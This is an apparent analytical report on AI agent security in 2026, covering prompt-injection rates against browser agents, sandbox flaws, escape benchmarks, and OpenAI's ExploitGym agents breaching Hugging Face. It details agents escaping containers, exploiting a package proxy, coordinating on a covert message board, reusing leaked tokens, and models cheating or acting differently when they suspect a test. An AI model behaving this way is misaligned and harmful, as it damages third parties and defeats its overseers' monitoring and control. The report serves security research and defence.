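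In June 2026, LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game, and most of the vendors had not fixed this by the end of the month (Horne, 2026, *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*). In September, *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an attack in which a malicious extension steers the agent in Chrome, Edge, Comet, Opera Neon or Claude in Chrome. This attack requires more of the attacker, who must first get the extension into the victim's browser.

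### How often injections succeed

Several groups have also measured how often such attacks work. Wang and colleagues had each agent handle private information on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then visit another site with planted text. They counted an attack as successful only if exactly the targeted information ended up on the second site. Their counts for Atlas, running GPT-5.5, add up to 99 successful attacks in 150 runs. The attacks succeeded in 29 of 30 runs on imitation Google Forms, where the attacker controls the whole page, and in 12 of 30 on imitation GitHub pages, where the attacker can only post.

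These figures may understate the danger. The researchers had to operate Atlas and Comet by hand, so they tested only hand-written attacks on them. On the open-source agents, they also tried attack text that a program had refined over many rounds, which generally worked better. With one agent and one pair of sites, for example, the success rate rose from 42% to 84%.

Anthropic publishes rates for its own models. VentureBeat reports the February 2026 rates for Claude Opus 4.6 in a test where the model operated a graphical interface. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of a later Anthropic report, gives a rate for Claude Mythos Preview in a browser, and The Decoder covers the newer Claude Opus 5.

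| Model or agent | Test | Attempts and defences | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas with GPT-5.5 | Moving data between sites | One per run, 150 runs; product's own defences | 66% | Wang and colleagues |
| Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Moving data between sites | One per run, 150 runs; product's own defences | 61% | Wang and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 attempt, no safeguards | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
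| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, no safeguards | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Browser | No safeguards | 0.7% (1 of 148) | *Prompt Injection Robustness* |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser | 129 scenarios, Anthropic's own software | 0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | General test by the firm Gray Swan | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |

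The number of attempts matters because an attacker can post many versions of a planted text and needs only one to work. If each attempt on Opus 4.6 had been independent, with a 17.8% chance of success, about 95% of attacks would have succeeded within 15 attempts. But 21% still failed after 200, so the model must have resisted some attacks far more reliably than others.

Anthropic's newer models do much better, but a score of zero in 129 scenarios is compatible with a true rate of around 2%, and Anthropic chose the scenarios. The gap between that score and the 66% for Atlas could have several causes. Wang and colleagues tested other companies' browsers with other models, and in their tests the agent had always just handled the information the attacker wanted. An outside test of Opus 5 on the same sites would help separate these causes. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December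 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a defence that doesn't rely on the model's judgement. It labels each piece of data with the site it came from and keeps the label as the agent rewrites the data. If the agent is about to enter the data on a different site, SOPGuard stops and asks the user. In an open-source browser, SOPGuard cut successful transfers to zero and increased running time by 2% to 6%.

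This looks like the right kind of limit, although it depends on users reading one more approval prompt. It also covers only the movement of data between sites. It would probably catch an agent sending a user's emails to an attacker's site, but it wouldn't catch one deleting a cloud server.

### The Vercel Sandbox flaw

A hosted sandbox runs an agent's code on a cloud provider's computers, away from the user's files. Vercel, a cloud hosting company, gives each sandbox a small virtual machine and runs a firewall outside it, where the agent's code can't alter the rules. When the code opens an encrypted connection, the firewall reads the name of the requested site and checks it against the customer's allowlist. It normally passes the rest of the connection through without decrypting it, as Tuttle (2026) explains in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*.

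Smalley (2026) reported in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* on October 13 that the security startup AIR had found a way around this filter. Code in the sandbox sends an approved server a specially made digital certificate, a file that computers use to prove identity. When the server processes the certificate, it contacts an address the attacker controls, and that request can carry data from the sandbox. The firewall registers only a connection to an approved site.

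The attack gets past the network filter but does not escape the virtual machine. An attacker first needs to control what runs in the sandbox, for instance through a prompt injection, and the allowlist has to include a server that reacts to certificates in this way. According to AIR, the agent doesn't need to take over that server.

Vercel had no patch when Smalley wrote. Niv Hoffman, AIR's chief technology officer, said Vercel had told AIR it needed time because it was unclear how to patch the flaw. AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. In the meantime, customers can use Vercel's firewall to keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox, but that wouldn't protect source code or other files the agent has to read from a leak.

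Vercel knew of this type of problem. In August, Tuttle listed "a trusted package service turned into a relay" among the ways code had escaped from sandboxes. A week later, Vercel (2026) offered researchers up to $1 million in total for escapes reported between August 18 and September 1, and counted defeating the firewall as an escape. AIR published its finding six weeks after the contest closed and thought the flaw was longstanding, so either the contestants missed it or it was still unfixed when the contest ended.

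### The Terrarium flaw

Terrarium is an open-source sandbox from the AI company Cohere for running Python code written by users or language models. According to The Hacker News, other organisations install it on their own servers. The code runs in an inner layer, Pyodide, which is a version of Python that works inside a JavaScript program. The JavaScript program runs in an outer layer, a container.

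The inner layer failed because Terrarium gave the Python code a stand-in for an object that web browsers normally supply, and the stand-in still had links to the JavaScript program around it. According to CERT/CC's *Terrarium contains a vulnerability that allows arbitrary code execution* (2026), code could follow those links out of Pyodide and run commands as root inside the container. It could then read secrets stored there, reach databases on the same network and perhaps break out of the container. The official description mentions root privileges "on a host process", but this host is the JavaScript program, and the container still separated the code from the underlying computer.

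An attacker needed only a way to submit code, which Terrarium is designed to provide. OSV's *CVE-2026-5752* (2026) gives a severity of 9.3 and lists no special privileges or user action as necessary.

Reports disagree about whether the flaw was fixed because the facts changed within days. Cohere was no longer maintaining Terrarium when CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the flaw on April 21, 2026. Early reports such as Claw Times' *Cohere Terrarium Sandbox Escape (CVE-2026-5752, CVSS 9.3) Enables Root Code Execution* therefore said that no patch existed. By April 24, CERT/CC had revised its notice to say that Cohere had fixed the flaw in version 1.0.1, declared that release the last and archived the project.

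CIRCL's *CVE-2026-5752 (GCVE-0-2026-5752)* reproduces a CVE record that wrongly lists Terrarium 1.0.1, the repaired version, as affected, probably because the record was last updated a day before CERT/CC's revision. A company that checks its software against the record could conclude that 1.0.1 is still vulnerable. Terrarium will also get no further fixes.

### Misused authority and failed limits

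In the attacks by Brave and Zenity, the agents mostly used powers that their developers had given them. Browsing agents normally open Gmail, and doing so is wrong only when the user doesn't want it. A developer can train the model to resist attacks, remove some of the agent's powers or have it ask the user for approval more often, but each either leaves some attacks working or makes the agent less useful. In Terrarium, by contrast, code did something that no customer was supposed to be able to permit. Cohere could correct the faulty object, and anyone can check whether the old escape route still works.

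The Vercel flaw resembles the browser cases. The filter failed because the customer had approved a server that could do more than the customer realised.

Amazon's hosted sandbox, AgentCore Code Interpreter, had a mode without network access that still allowed lookups of internet domain names. Researchers at the security firm BeyondTrust used those lookups to send data out of the sandbox. The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that Amazon called this intended behaviour and directed customers who need complete isolation to another mode. That answer is hard to defend, because customers would take the setting to mean no network access.

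BeyondTrust later found two flaws in a helper program for the same service, which allowed a malicious package name to run a command inside the sandbox. Amazon fixed both, although its first fix did not prevent the second flaw. The flaws did not break the virtual machine's isolation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, and the possible damage depended on which permissions the customer had given the sandbox. A hosted agent with broad permissions therefore has much the same problem as a browsing agent in a logged-in browser.

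Browsing agents have ordinary software flaws too. Researchers found that an outdated third-party component let attackers run a script on an Anthropic web address and use it to control the Claude extension for Chrome. BeyondMachines reports that this flaw, called ShadowPrompt, affected every version before 1.0.41, which Anthropic released on January 15, 2026.

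## Controlled tests of whether models can and do leave a sandbox

In the demonstrations by Pillar, Brave and Zenity, people worked out the attack beforehand and planted text to steer the agent through it. Other researchers have tested what models do without that guidance. Some of their tests measure capability and others measure propensity, and a model can score high on one and low on the other. Capability is whether a model can get out of a sandbox when told to, and propensity is whether it crosses a limit when nobody has asked it to.

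### SandboxEscapeBench

The main capability test is SandboxEscapeBench, a container test that Marchand and colleagues from the University of Oxford and AISI released in March 2026. Each of its 18 scenarios has a planted weakness in the container and a protected file on the virtual machine around it. A run succeeds only if the model submits the exact text of that file.

The model gets a shell and, in most scenarios, administrator rights inside the container. The prompt tells the model that it is in a container and should get out, and that it is working for an ethical security company with permission to do so. The prompt does not name the weakness.

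Four scenarios involve weaknesses in orchestration (the software that manages many containers at once), eight in the runtime that starts and runs a container, and six in the kernel. The simplest weaknesses are configuration mistakes, such as giving a container control of the service that launches other containers. The hardest are mostly unpatched kernel flaws. A security expert graded the scenarios by how long an experienced professional would need, from 1 (under ten minutes) to 5 (one or two hours). Two other experts mostly gave similar grades.

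The table shows the share of successful runs, with five runs per scenario. The first four models had up to 100 million tokens per run, and the others had up to 2.5 million.

| Model | Level 1 (3 scenarios) | Level 2 (3) | Level 3 (7) | Level 4 (2) | Level 5 (3) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100% | 100% | 86% | 30% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100% | 100% | 71% | 0% | 47% | 68% |
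| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 69% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 87% | 66% | 0% | 47% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 14% | 52% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 41% | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |

(The paper is not consistent about Opus 4.5. Its text gives overall rates of 49% and 56% in different places and reports no success at level 5.)

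Most of the larger models escaped through the simple mistakes every time. This is the most practical result because, according to AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, such mistakes easily arise in developer tools and hastily built test environments. At higher levels, difficulty for humans is a poorer predictor of whether models escape. Several models failed every run at level 4 but solved a third or more at level 5. Both level 4 scenarios concern orchestration, while the level 5 flaws have well-known published exploits, which the models may have seen in training.

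AISI reports that every successful breakout in the original tests used a previously disclosed weakness. This is partly because the researchers planted only documented weaknesses, and it does not show that models cannot find new ones. Careful configuration and timely patching would have removed the planted weaknesses. Marchand and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on an ordinary container alone, and they cite British government guidance that recommends a virtual machine as the minimum. They did not test whether models can break out of the virtual machine.

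During development, models also found four escape routes that the researchers had not intended. Two used default login settings on the virtual machine, and the other two used kernel flaws other than the planted one. The researchers closed all four. They were building a sandbox specifically to test escapes, so a busy software team is likely to miss more holes than they did.

### What a larger budget buys

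Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. A model that fails at a small budget may therefore succeed at a larger one, and part of the gap between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview in the table comes from the longer runs. Many of the original runs cost around a dollar, so retrying is cheap.

On the harder scenarios, the gains levelled off, largely because the models crashed their own sandboxes. A failed kernel exploit can crash the machine it runs on, leaving the agent unable to continue. This happened in all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed runs and in about half to two-thirds of the failures of the other three newer models. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because in real use it would attract attention. Mythos Preview still solved every scenario at least once in five tries, so the public benchmark is now of little use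 for measuring stronger models. AISI keeps a private set of scenarios for its own tests.

Comparing runs with and without a hint about the weakness separates a model's ability to find the weakness from its ability to exploit it. With a small budget, hints helped both GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a great deal. With a larger budget, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks, but GPT-5 did about as well without it.

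Even these scores depend partly on whether a model is willing to attempt the task. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, and in about 46% of its runs it wrote something that looked like a refusal, often a demand for proof of authorisation. In 92% of its failed runs, it stopped working before the budget ran out. Its 27% score is therefore a lower bound on its ability. The older Claude models hardly ever refused, but a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs when AISI told it to leave a simulated sandbox, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). According to the same report, 45% of the attempts it did make in the least protected version succeeded without an alarm.

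### The instructed escape of Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview that an earlier internal version of the model had escaped a sandbox meant to be secure. The model was working on a computer that could connect to only a few fixed services. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the card, a simulated user played by the testers told the model to try to escape and to notify the researcher in charge. The model built a multi-step exploit, gained broad access to the internet and reported its success.

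The model then published technical details of the escape on several obscure but public websites without being asked, according to *Новая модель ИИ Anthropic «сбежала» из изолированного компьютера* in the Russian-language outlet The Insider.

The escape is evidence of capability, because the model was following an instruction. It adds to the evidence from SandboxEscapeBench, where researchers had planted the weaknesses and the barrier was a container rather than a limit on network access. The posting is evidence of propensity and is more worrying, since a reasonable person asked to test a sandbox would not publish instructions for escaping it. But a single episode cannot show how often this happens. The most severe incidents all involved versions that predated Anthropic's most effective training against such behaviour.

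### Crossing a limit unprompted

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic measured how often later models escaped a deliberately weakened sandbox. It ran them through more than 1,800 scenarios, and most of the tasks could only be solved by escaping. In those scenarios, a model could either leave the task unfinished or use credentials or files outside its limits.

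Mythos 5.2 used them in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. Two older models had far higher rates, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. If each scenario ran once, the margin of error on the lowest figures is a little under one percentage point. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could therefore be due to chance, but the fall from Mythos 5 is much too large for that.

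Because the sandbox was weak, these figures mostly reflect what the models were willing to do. That willingness fell even though the models became more skilled. An engineer at Mozilla told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding flaws in the Firefox browser.

AISI similarly saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated in AISI's own cybersecurity tests. The tasks had an intended solution and clear rules, and nobody prompted the models to break the rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, over 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five, although it was by far the best at escaping containers when instructed to. AISI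 attributes much of the variation to how developers train their models.

These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's, because cheating here included searching the internet for the answer, which is much milder than using someone else's credentials. The GPT models often searched for answers, while the Claude models mostly got around sandbox restrictions. The true rates may also be higher, because the language model AISI used to detect cheating may have missed cases. AISI found that the models did not reliably report what they had done, so asking them would not have solved this problem.

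### From a test rate to a deployment

Agents run many times, so even a 3.1% chance of a crossing per run makes at least one crossing likely. If the runs are independent, the chance of at least one would be about 50% after 22 runs and 96% after 100 (1 − 0.969^100). At Mythos 5's rate of 39%, it would be about 92% after five runs.

The 3.1% rate comes from a test in which Anthropic weakened the sandbox and chose tasks that mostly could not be finished inside it. The rate in deployment is probably lower, because a normal coding job can usually be finished inside the sandbox, and a sound sandbox would block some of the attempts that succeeded here. The rate could be higher in some settings, for instance where a planted instruction pushes the agent towards the boundary. Crossings also happen in sandboxes that nobody has weakened on purpose. An outside partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit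 a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, an incident Anthropic rated low in severity.

The assumption that attempts are independent also fails, because an average hides how much success depends on the scenario. GPT-5 averaged 41% success at level 3 of SandboxEscapeBench, but it succeeded in at least 80% of runs on three of the seven scenarios and in none on the other four. Another hundred tries at one of those four would have been much less likely to succeed than the average suggests.

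Models' propensity to attack can vary just as widely. After Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test, Anthropic restarted the model many times from one point in the transcript. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

In the extreme case, Mythos 5.2 would always cross in 3.1% of situations and never in the rest. A company that gave its agent 100 different jobs, drawn at random from the test, would still have a 96% chance of at least one crossing. A company that ran one such job 100 times would have only a 3.1% chance of any crossing, but if one happened, it would happen in every run. Real deployments lie between these cases, and a company that copies one faulty configuration to all its agents is close to the second.

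The test rates are still useful for comparing models that faced the same scenarios. They give a company choosing between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2 good reason to prefer the newer one, but the company can't use the 3.1% rate to predict how many crossings to expect.

### Whether the model knows it is a test

All these figures could also mislead if models behave differently when they suspect a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends) in 96% of cases. Anthropic also found that the model voiced suspicion more often than the company's other recent models, and concedes that this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict.

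*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines a measure from the Mythos 5.2 system card that comes closer to capturing when a model acts on the possibility that it is being tested, rather than just considering it. Anthropic ran automated audits of the model's behaviour, and an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript. A judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

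cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changes behaviour, in direction or in size. The objection is fair, because the effect could go either way. A model that expects someone to grade it may be on its best behaviour, in which case 3.1% is too low. A model that thinks nothing is real may feel free to break things, in which case the figure is too high. There is some evidence for the latter. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during evaluations in which they had been told that they were in a simulation, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes, and AISI found that Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by treating real targets as simulated.

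As a deliberately extreme case, suppose that the model also suspected a test in 96% of the runs in Anthropic's sandbox test, and never crossed a limit in those runs. All the crossings would then come from the other 4% of runs, and the model would have crossed a limit in about 78% of those. There is no evidence of a split anywhere near this sharp, but the average crossing rate alone can't rule it out.

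Awareness probably does not explain most of the improvement between models, though, and training presumably made the larger difference. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, yet Mythos 5.1 crossed the sandbox's limits more than six times as often. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from a different set of transcripts.

Anthropic could reduce the uncertainty by publishing separate crossing rates for runs in which the model suspected a test and runs in which it didn't. Comparing the two rates still wouldn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the model is likely to suspect a test most often in the least realistic scenarios, and it may behave differently in those scenarios for other reasons.

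## How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a capability test that did not instruct them to leave their sandboxes. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives software with a specified weakness and has to produce an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the weakness. To prove that the exploit works, the agent retrieves a "flag", a piece of data that the exploit should make accessible. The instructions forbid getting the flag any other way, according to METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

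OpenAI ran ExploitGym without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity work in its products, because it wanted to measure its models' maximum capability. The agents involved in the break-in ran on either GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale, or a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to METR, about 95% of them ran on the research model.

Each agent worked in a container with no direct internet connection. The agent was meant to reach anything outside through Artifactory, a package proxy made by the software company JFrog and run by OpenAI on its own servers.

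### Notes in the package proxy

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but many of its research sandboxes shared an Artifactory credential that let agents store files as well as fetch them. The earliest file that OpenAI has traced to an agent dates from April 20. On May 8, an agent in training had a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive links it couldn't open. It tried to make Artifactory fetch them, but the attempt failed and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent stored a note asking for a protein database file it was missing, in case another agent had it. From May 13, more agents found such notes and added their own, using the proxy as a message board.

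None of this required a software flaw, but reaching the internet did. On May 26, agents got Artifactory to forward requests to outside addresses through server-side request forgery, a type of flaw that lets a client choose where a server connects. OpenAI's network limits were based on the assumption that a package proxy would only fetch packages. The limits did not stop the agents because their own connections still went no further than Artifactory.

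On the same day, other agents misused WebCache, a separate service that let some research tasks read web pages. They found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed publicly and used one to set up a small relay on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting this to the July break-in.

### Administrator rights and a rebuild

On June 26, agents working on ExploitGym became administrators of the Artifactory proxy by exploiting a flaw in how it renewed access tokens. The proxy accepted a forged token with an invalid signature and returned a genuine one with administrator rights. The agents created their own accounts and installed plugins that let them run commands on the proxy. OpenAI had assumed that a credential for installing packages could not be used to gain broader access.

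The agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory on July 4. OpenAI found the intrusion the next day, took the proxy offline and had a rebuilt copy running early on July 6. It stopped giving new research tasks the shared credential, blocked the flawed token routes and restricted the requests agents could make. It also reported the token flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

These repairs closed the routes that OpenAI knew about but left many sandboxes connected to one proxy, which was still online. At 00:06 UTC on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt proxy came up, agents reached a public bug-tracking site.

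Agents also revived the message board without the shared credential. They could create folders in the proxy's cache, so they wrote their messages in the folder names. According to METR, the minimal permissions for installing packages were enough for this. METR dates the first message on the main new board to about 23:00 UTC on July 8, while OpenAI lists the first write at 16:01. These are probably different events, because METR also found that the agent behind the board had learned to create folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help.

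### From the sandbox to the internet

On July 9, one agent escaped its container and gained root on the virtual machine hosting it. A second agent did the same independently that night, then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the connection even though the agent had root, so it reached the internet by exploiting Artifactory instead.

Using the internet through Artifactory was clumsy, and agents soon had a better route. A customer of Modal, which rents out cloud computing, had put an application online with no login. The application was for CyberGym, a benchmark similar to ExploitGym. Agents exploited it on July 9 and gained root in the customer's container, where they could run scripts, send requests under other people's credentials and keep their tools. OpenAI, as quoted by METR, says this helped because access to Hugging Face was blocked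 from OpenAI's own containers.

Modal has said that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". That fits the rest of the account, in which the agents took over an application that one customer had exposed and stayed inside that customer's container. The customer had in effect assumed that nobody hostile would find the application.

The agents also collected credentials that other people had left in public. On July 9, they found a login for an account on a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1, and used the account to store data and attack tools. The next morning, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens (METR's account mentions two) in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. In a July 28 update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four services besides Hugging Face, and had only read from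 two of the accounts. A service normally treats anyone who presents a valid token as its owner, including, in this case, an agent in another company's test.

### Inside Hugging Face

When someone uploads a dataset to Hugging Face, production machines called workers open it, partly so the site can show a preview. Anyone with a user's write token could therefore give a worker a file to process, and the design relied on that file being passive data.

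At 04:38 UTC on July 11, a Hugging Face worker opened a dataset that referred it to files on the worker itself, and it returned those files as though they were part of the dataset. The files contained production credentials. At 16:07 UTC later that day, an agent ran a command on a worker through a template injection, a flaw in which a program evaluates text from a settings file as code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company has closed the code-execution paths used for initial access.

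The isolation between the worker and the systems around it failed next. The worker held credentials for the software that manages Hugging Face's containers, and an agent used them to gain root access to the underlying machine. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrative and host-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They exchanged instructions and results with the compromised workers through a public Hugging Face dataset.

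The agents took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, code repositories, messaging system and VPN, the service that admits staff computers to the internal network. Late on July 12, they used a VPN credential to add the Modal customer's container to that network. Hugging Face protected its code repositories partly by checking where connections came from, and the container now appeared to be inside the network. The agents downloaded four private repositories early on July 13.

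They also changed a private source repository and opened a draft code change, which caused Hugging Face's automated build system to run their small test program. Nobody merged the change, and it did not reach any released software. This was probably the closest the agents came to affecting Hugging Face's users.

Most of the agents had already stopped by then. METR found that a large share of the agents on the board, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 UTC on July 12. METR doesn't know why, but it suspects that something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

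### The same proxy, again

The attack on OpenAI's own systems continued after Hugging Face was secure. On July 13, agents found another way to run code on Artifactory and stole the key it uses to sign access tokens. Earlier agents had left that key material in a part of the proxy's cache that anyone could read. On July 19, agents from a different internal model found it and made themselves administrators again. Agents also used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to get from an Artifactory container to its host machine. By that afternoon, they had administrator rights over a cluster and had read 956 entries in the service where OpenAI keeps passwords and keys.

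OpenAI treats these events as separate from the break-in at Hugging Face, and they happened too late to contribute to it. But they involved the same proxy and depended partly on what the earlier agents had left there.

| First known use | Type of flaw in Artifactory | Boundary crossed | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Server-side request forgery | Sandbox to internet | OpenAI restricted agents' requests, July 5–6 |
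| June 26 | Faulty signature check in token renewal | Ordinary user to administrator | OpenAI blocked the routes and told JFrog, July 6 |
| July 8–9 | Zero-day in the rebuilt proxy's request handling | Sandbox to internet | JFrog released a fix in July |
| July 9 | Confusion over which stored container image a request meant | An agent's image under a trusted name | OpenAI found no sign that any task ran the image |
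| July 13 | Unsafe processing of package data | Proxy user to code running on the proxy | OpenAI deployed a mitigation on July 20 |

JFrog confirmed in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that the models had found zero-days in self-hosted Artifactory. It says it protected its cloud customers automatically and told the others to upgrade. Willison (2026) found eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in JFrog's release notes, while Security Affairs' *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* reports nine flaws. When JFrog published the fixes, neither JFrog nor OpenAI would confirm which of the numbered flaws the agents had used, according to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*. OpenAI's August report gives a CVE number for only one of the flaws, the image confusion.

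JFrog also says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the "first security event", but doesn't say which event it means. If it means the crash on July 4, the claim is effectively wrong, because the quick rebuild of the proxy fixed only some of the flaws. Agents got through the rebuilt proxy on July 8 and took it over on July 13.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cites reports that attackers were exploiting a later Artifactory flaw by September. No public evidence connects this exploitation to OpenAI's agents.

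### How large it was

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym from July 7. METR found that roughly 1,200 of them used the main message board, and that about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face. They sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. The board held about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split to fit into folder names.

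Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions instead. Its technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 of them between July 9 and July 13. Investigators took most of these from logs they recovered from the Modal customer's container and matched them with Hugging Face's own records. The figure includes only what they could recover, and it also covers preparations outside Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. The daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* puts 7,677 of the total, or 44%, on July 11.

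According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers and gained root on at least one production machine. However, Hugging Face reports that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records they read were technical data about search queries.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (the applications that users host there), and its check of published software packages found no problems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

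Despite these assurances, the stolen material may not have stayed private. The agents stored tools and data in public Hugging Face repositories and encrypted some of it. The security firm HiddenLayer found two of those repositories open to any visitor. Copies of the files also remain on VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, where researchers with a paid subscription can download them.

### What an allowlisted service lends to a sandbox

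The break-in fit GitLab's rule that a workload able to take over an allowlisted service can reach whatever that service can reach. This is called transitive access, and in July it extended through several more systems. The agents used the proxy to reach the Modal customer's container, and from there they uploaded datasets to Hugging Face. The Hugging Face workers that opened the datasets held credentials for the internal network, which gave access to the code repositories. OpenAI's sandbox rules presumably never listed those repositories, and no one could have predicted from the rules that agents would reach them.

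A short allowlist can therefore be misleading, especially if a client can influence where a listed service connects. The most cautious remedy for a package proxy is a fixed store of approved packages with no live connection. A less drastic one is a separate firewall on the proxy's outbound side that lets it contact only the package registries. That would probably have made the request forgery much less useful, but some risk would remain because some code-hosting sites host almost any kind of content.

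Both have drawbacks. An agent that needs an unusual package can't get it from a fixed store, so its test result may reflect the missing package instead of its skill. OpenAI says that its controls balanced security against the need for packages and browsing, based on how it understood the threat at the time. That explanation is reasonable for the choice in April but less convincing for July 7, because OpenAI had found two days earlier that agents had taken over the proxy. The flaw they used next was still unknown, but it was already clear that they could find flaws in this program.

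OpenAI now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which should make it harder for an agent to gain root on the host machine. Stronger isolation of the container would not have solved the problem by itself, though, because an agent in a perfect virtual machine can still send requests to a proxy on its allowlist.

A shared credential that can write to a common store also weakens the separation between sandboxes, because whatever one agent leaves there is available to all of them and the service can't easily tell who wrote what. JFrog also concludes that an upload credential left behind can serve as a shared memory. The rebuild shows that removing the credential isn't enough, since agents started writing again as soon as they found another part of the proxy that would hold text. To keep sandboxes separate, a developer has to give each its own copy of the service or make sure that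 nothing an agent does there is visible to the next agent.

Sharing information made the agents considerably more effective. On July 11, Hugging Face's production credentials were on the message board 26 minutes after a worker first disclosed them. Sharing also meant that the agents' runs were not independent, because if one agent in a thousand finds a way out and posts it, the other 999 no longer have to find it. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them joined the attack.

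### How the account changed

The public learned all this in stages over six weeks. OpenAI gave a talk at the Black Hat conference on August 5, and Willison (2026) assembled a chronology from it in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. OpenAI released its full report three weeks after the talk.

| Date in 2026 | Who published | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An autonomous agent system had broken in; its operator and model were unknown |
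| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped through a zero-day in a package proxy it did not name |
| July 27 | Hugging Face and JFrog | The 17,600 actions and five datasets; flaws in self-hosted Artifactory |
| July 28 | OpenAI | Artifactory as the way out; accounts on four other services |
| August 5 | OpenAI | The message board and the attack on OpenAI's own systems |
| August 26 | OpenAI | Agents' activity since April; 41 workers and four repositories |
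| August 26 | METR with Redwood Research | The number of agents and how they worked together |

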